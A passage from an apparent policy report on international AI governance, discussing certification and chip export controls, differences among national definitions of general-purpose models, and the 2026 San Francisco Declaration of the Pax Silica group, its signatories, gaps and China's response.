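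Import bans would be the hardest part to enforce. Barrett points out that officials could hardly work out the greenhouse gases emitted in making every traded product. A customs officer would have the same trouble finding out whether a company had used an uncertified AI model to design a car or answer its customers' emails. A ban on exporting chips is more practical, because members want to control the chips themselves.

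Certification also requires a standard that different legal systems can meet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of them address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical trigger. A quarter of the instruments govern a single sector, such as finance.

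An international assessor would therefore have to decide whether, for example, a law about AI-generated content is equivalent to one that applies from 10²⁵ FLOP. If the assessor accepted both, some large training runs could go unregulated. If it accepted only the numerical rule, most of these jurisdictions would need new laws. Assessing only the text of the laws would also repeat the mistake governments made with company ownership, where strict rules did not reliably lead to honest checks.

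### The San Francisco Declaration

At the end of 2026, the closest thing to an allied core was Pax Silica, a group that the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* notes that India and Brazil were not among the first participants. India soon joined, and by the June 2026 summit the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean cites critics who call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and who complain that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

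On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Anews lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that they share the task of protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also want to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers.

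None of the reported commitments includes customer checks, reports on computing use or inspections of data centres. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes the declaration as a non-binding political agreement with no funding. On Barrett's theory, it is easy to sign because it requires so little.

Pax Silica's working groups could lead to something more specific. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) lists five proposed groups, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs" and one on security and resilience. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The declaration mentions theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, so a shared record of where advanced chips go would fit its purpose, but reporting what a British or Indian developer trains with those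 chips would be a much larger step.

Coverage is another weakness, because neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, was among the ten signatories. Anews, citing the Financial Times, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week. EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The dispute over the word arose because the White House now requires American officials to call AI "super intelligence", regardless of its capabilities.

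In the Johor example, five of the eight parties come from countries that signed: the Singaporean building owner, the Japanese operator, the American reseller, the firm in Dubai and the Indian laboratory. Malaysia did not sign, nor did Ireland or the Netherlands, the home countries of the chip owner and the provider. Even if the ten governments turned their declaration into binding rules, those rules would not cover the Dutch provider, which has the billing records, or Malaysia, which could send in an inspector.

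China's official reaction was hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published on 25 November, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. The article still listed only the United States and nine partners, so the Europeans may not have signed by then. If the group later added compute monitoring, it could build on its members' habits of cooperation, but China would probably be no easier to bring in.
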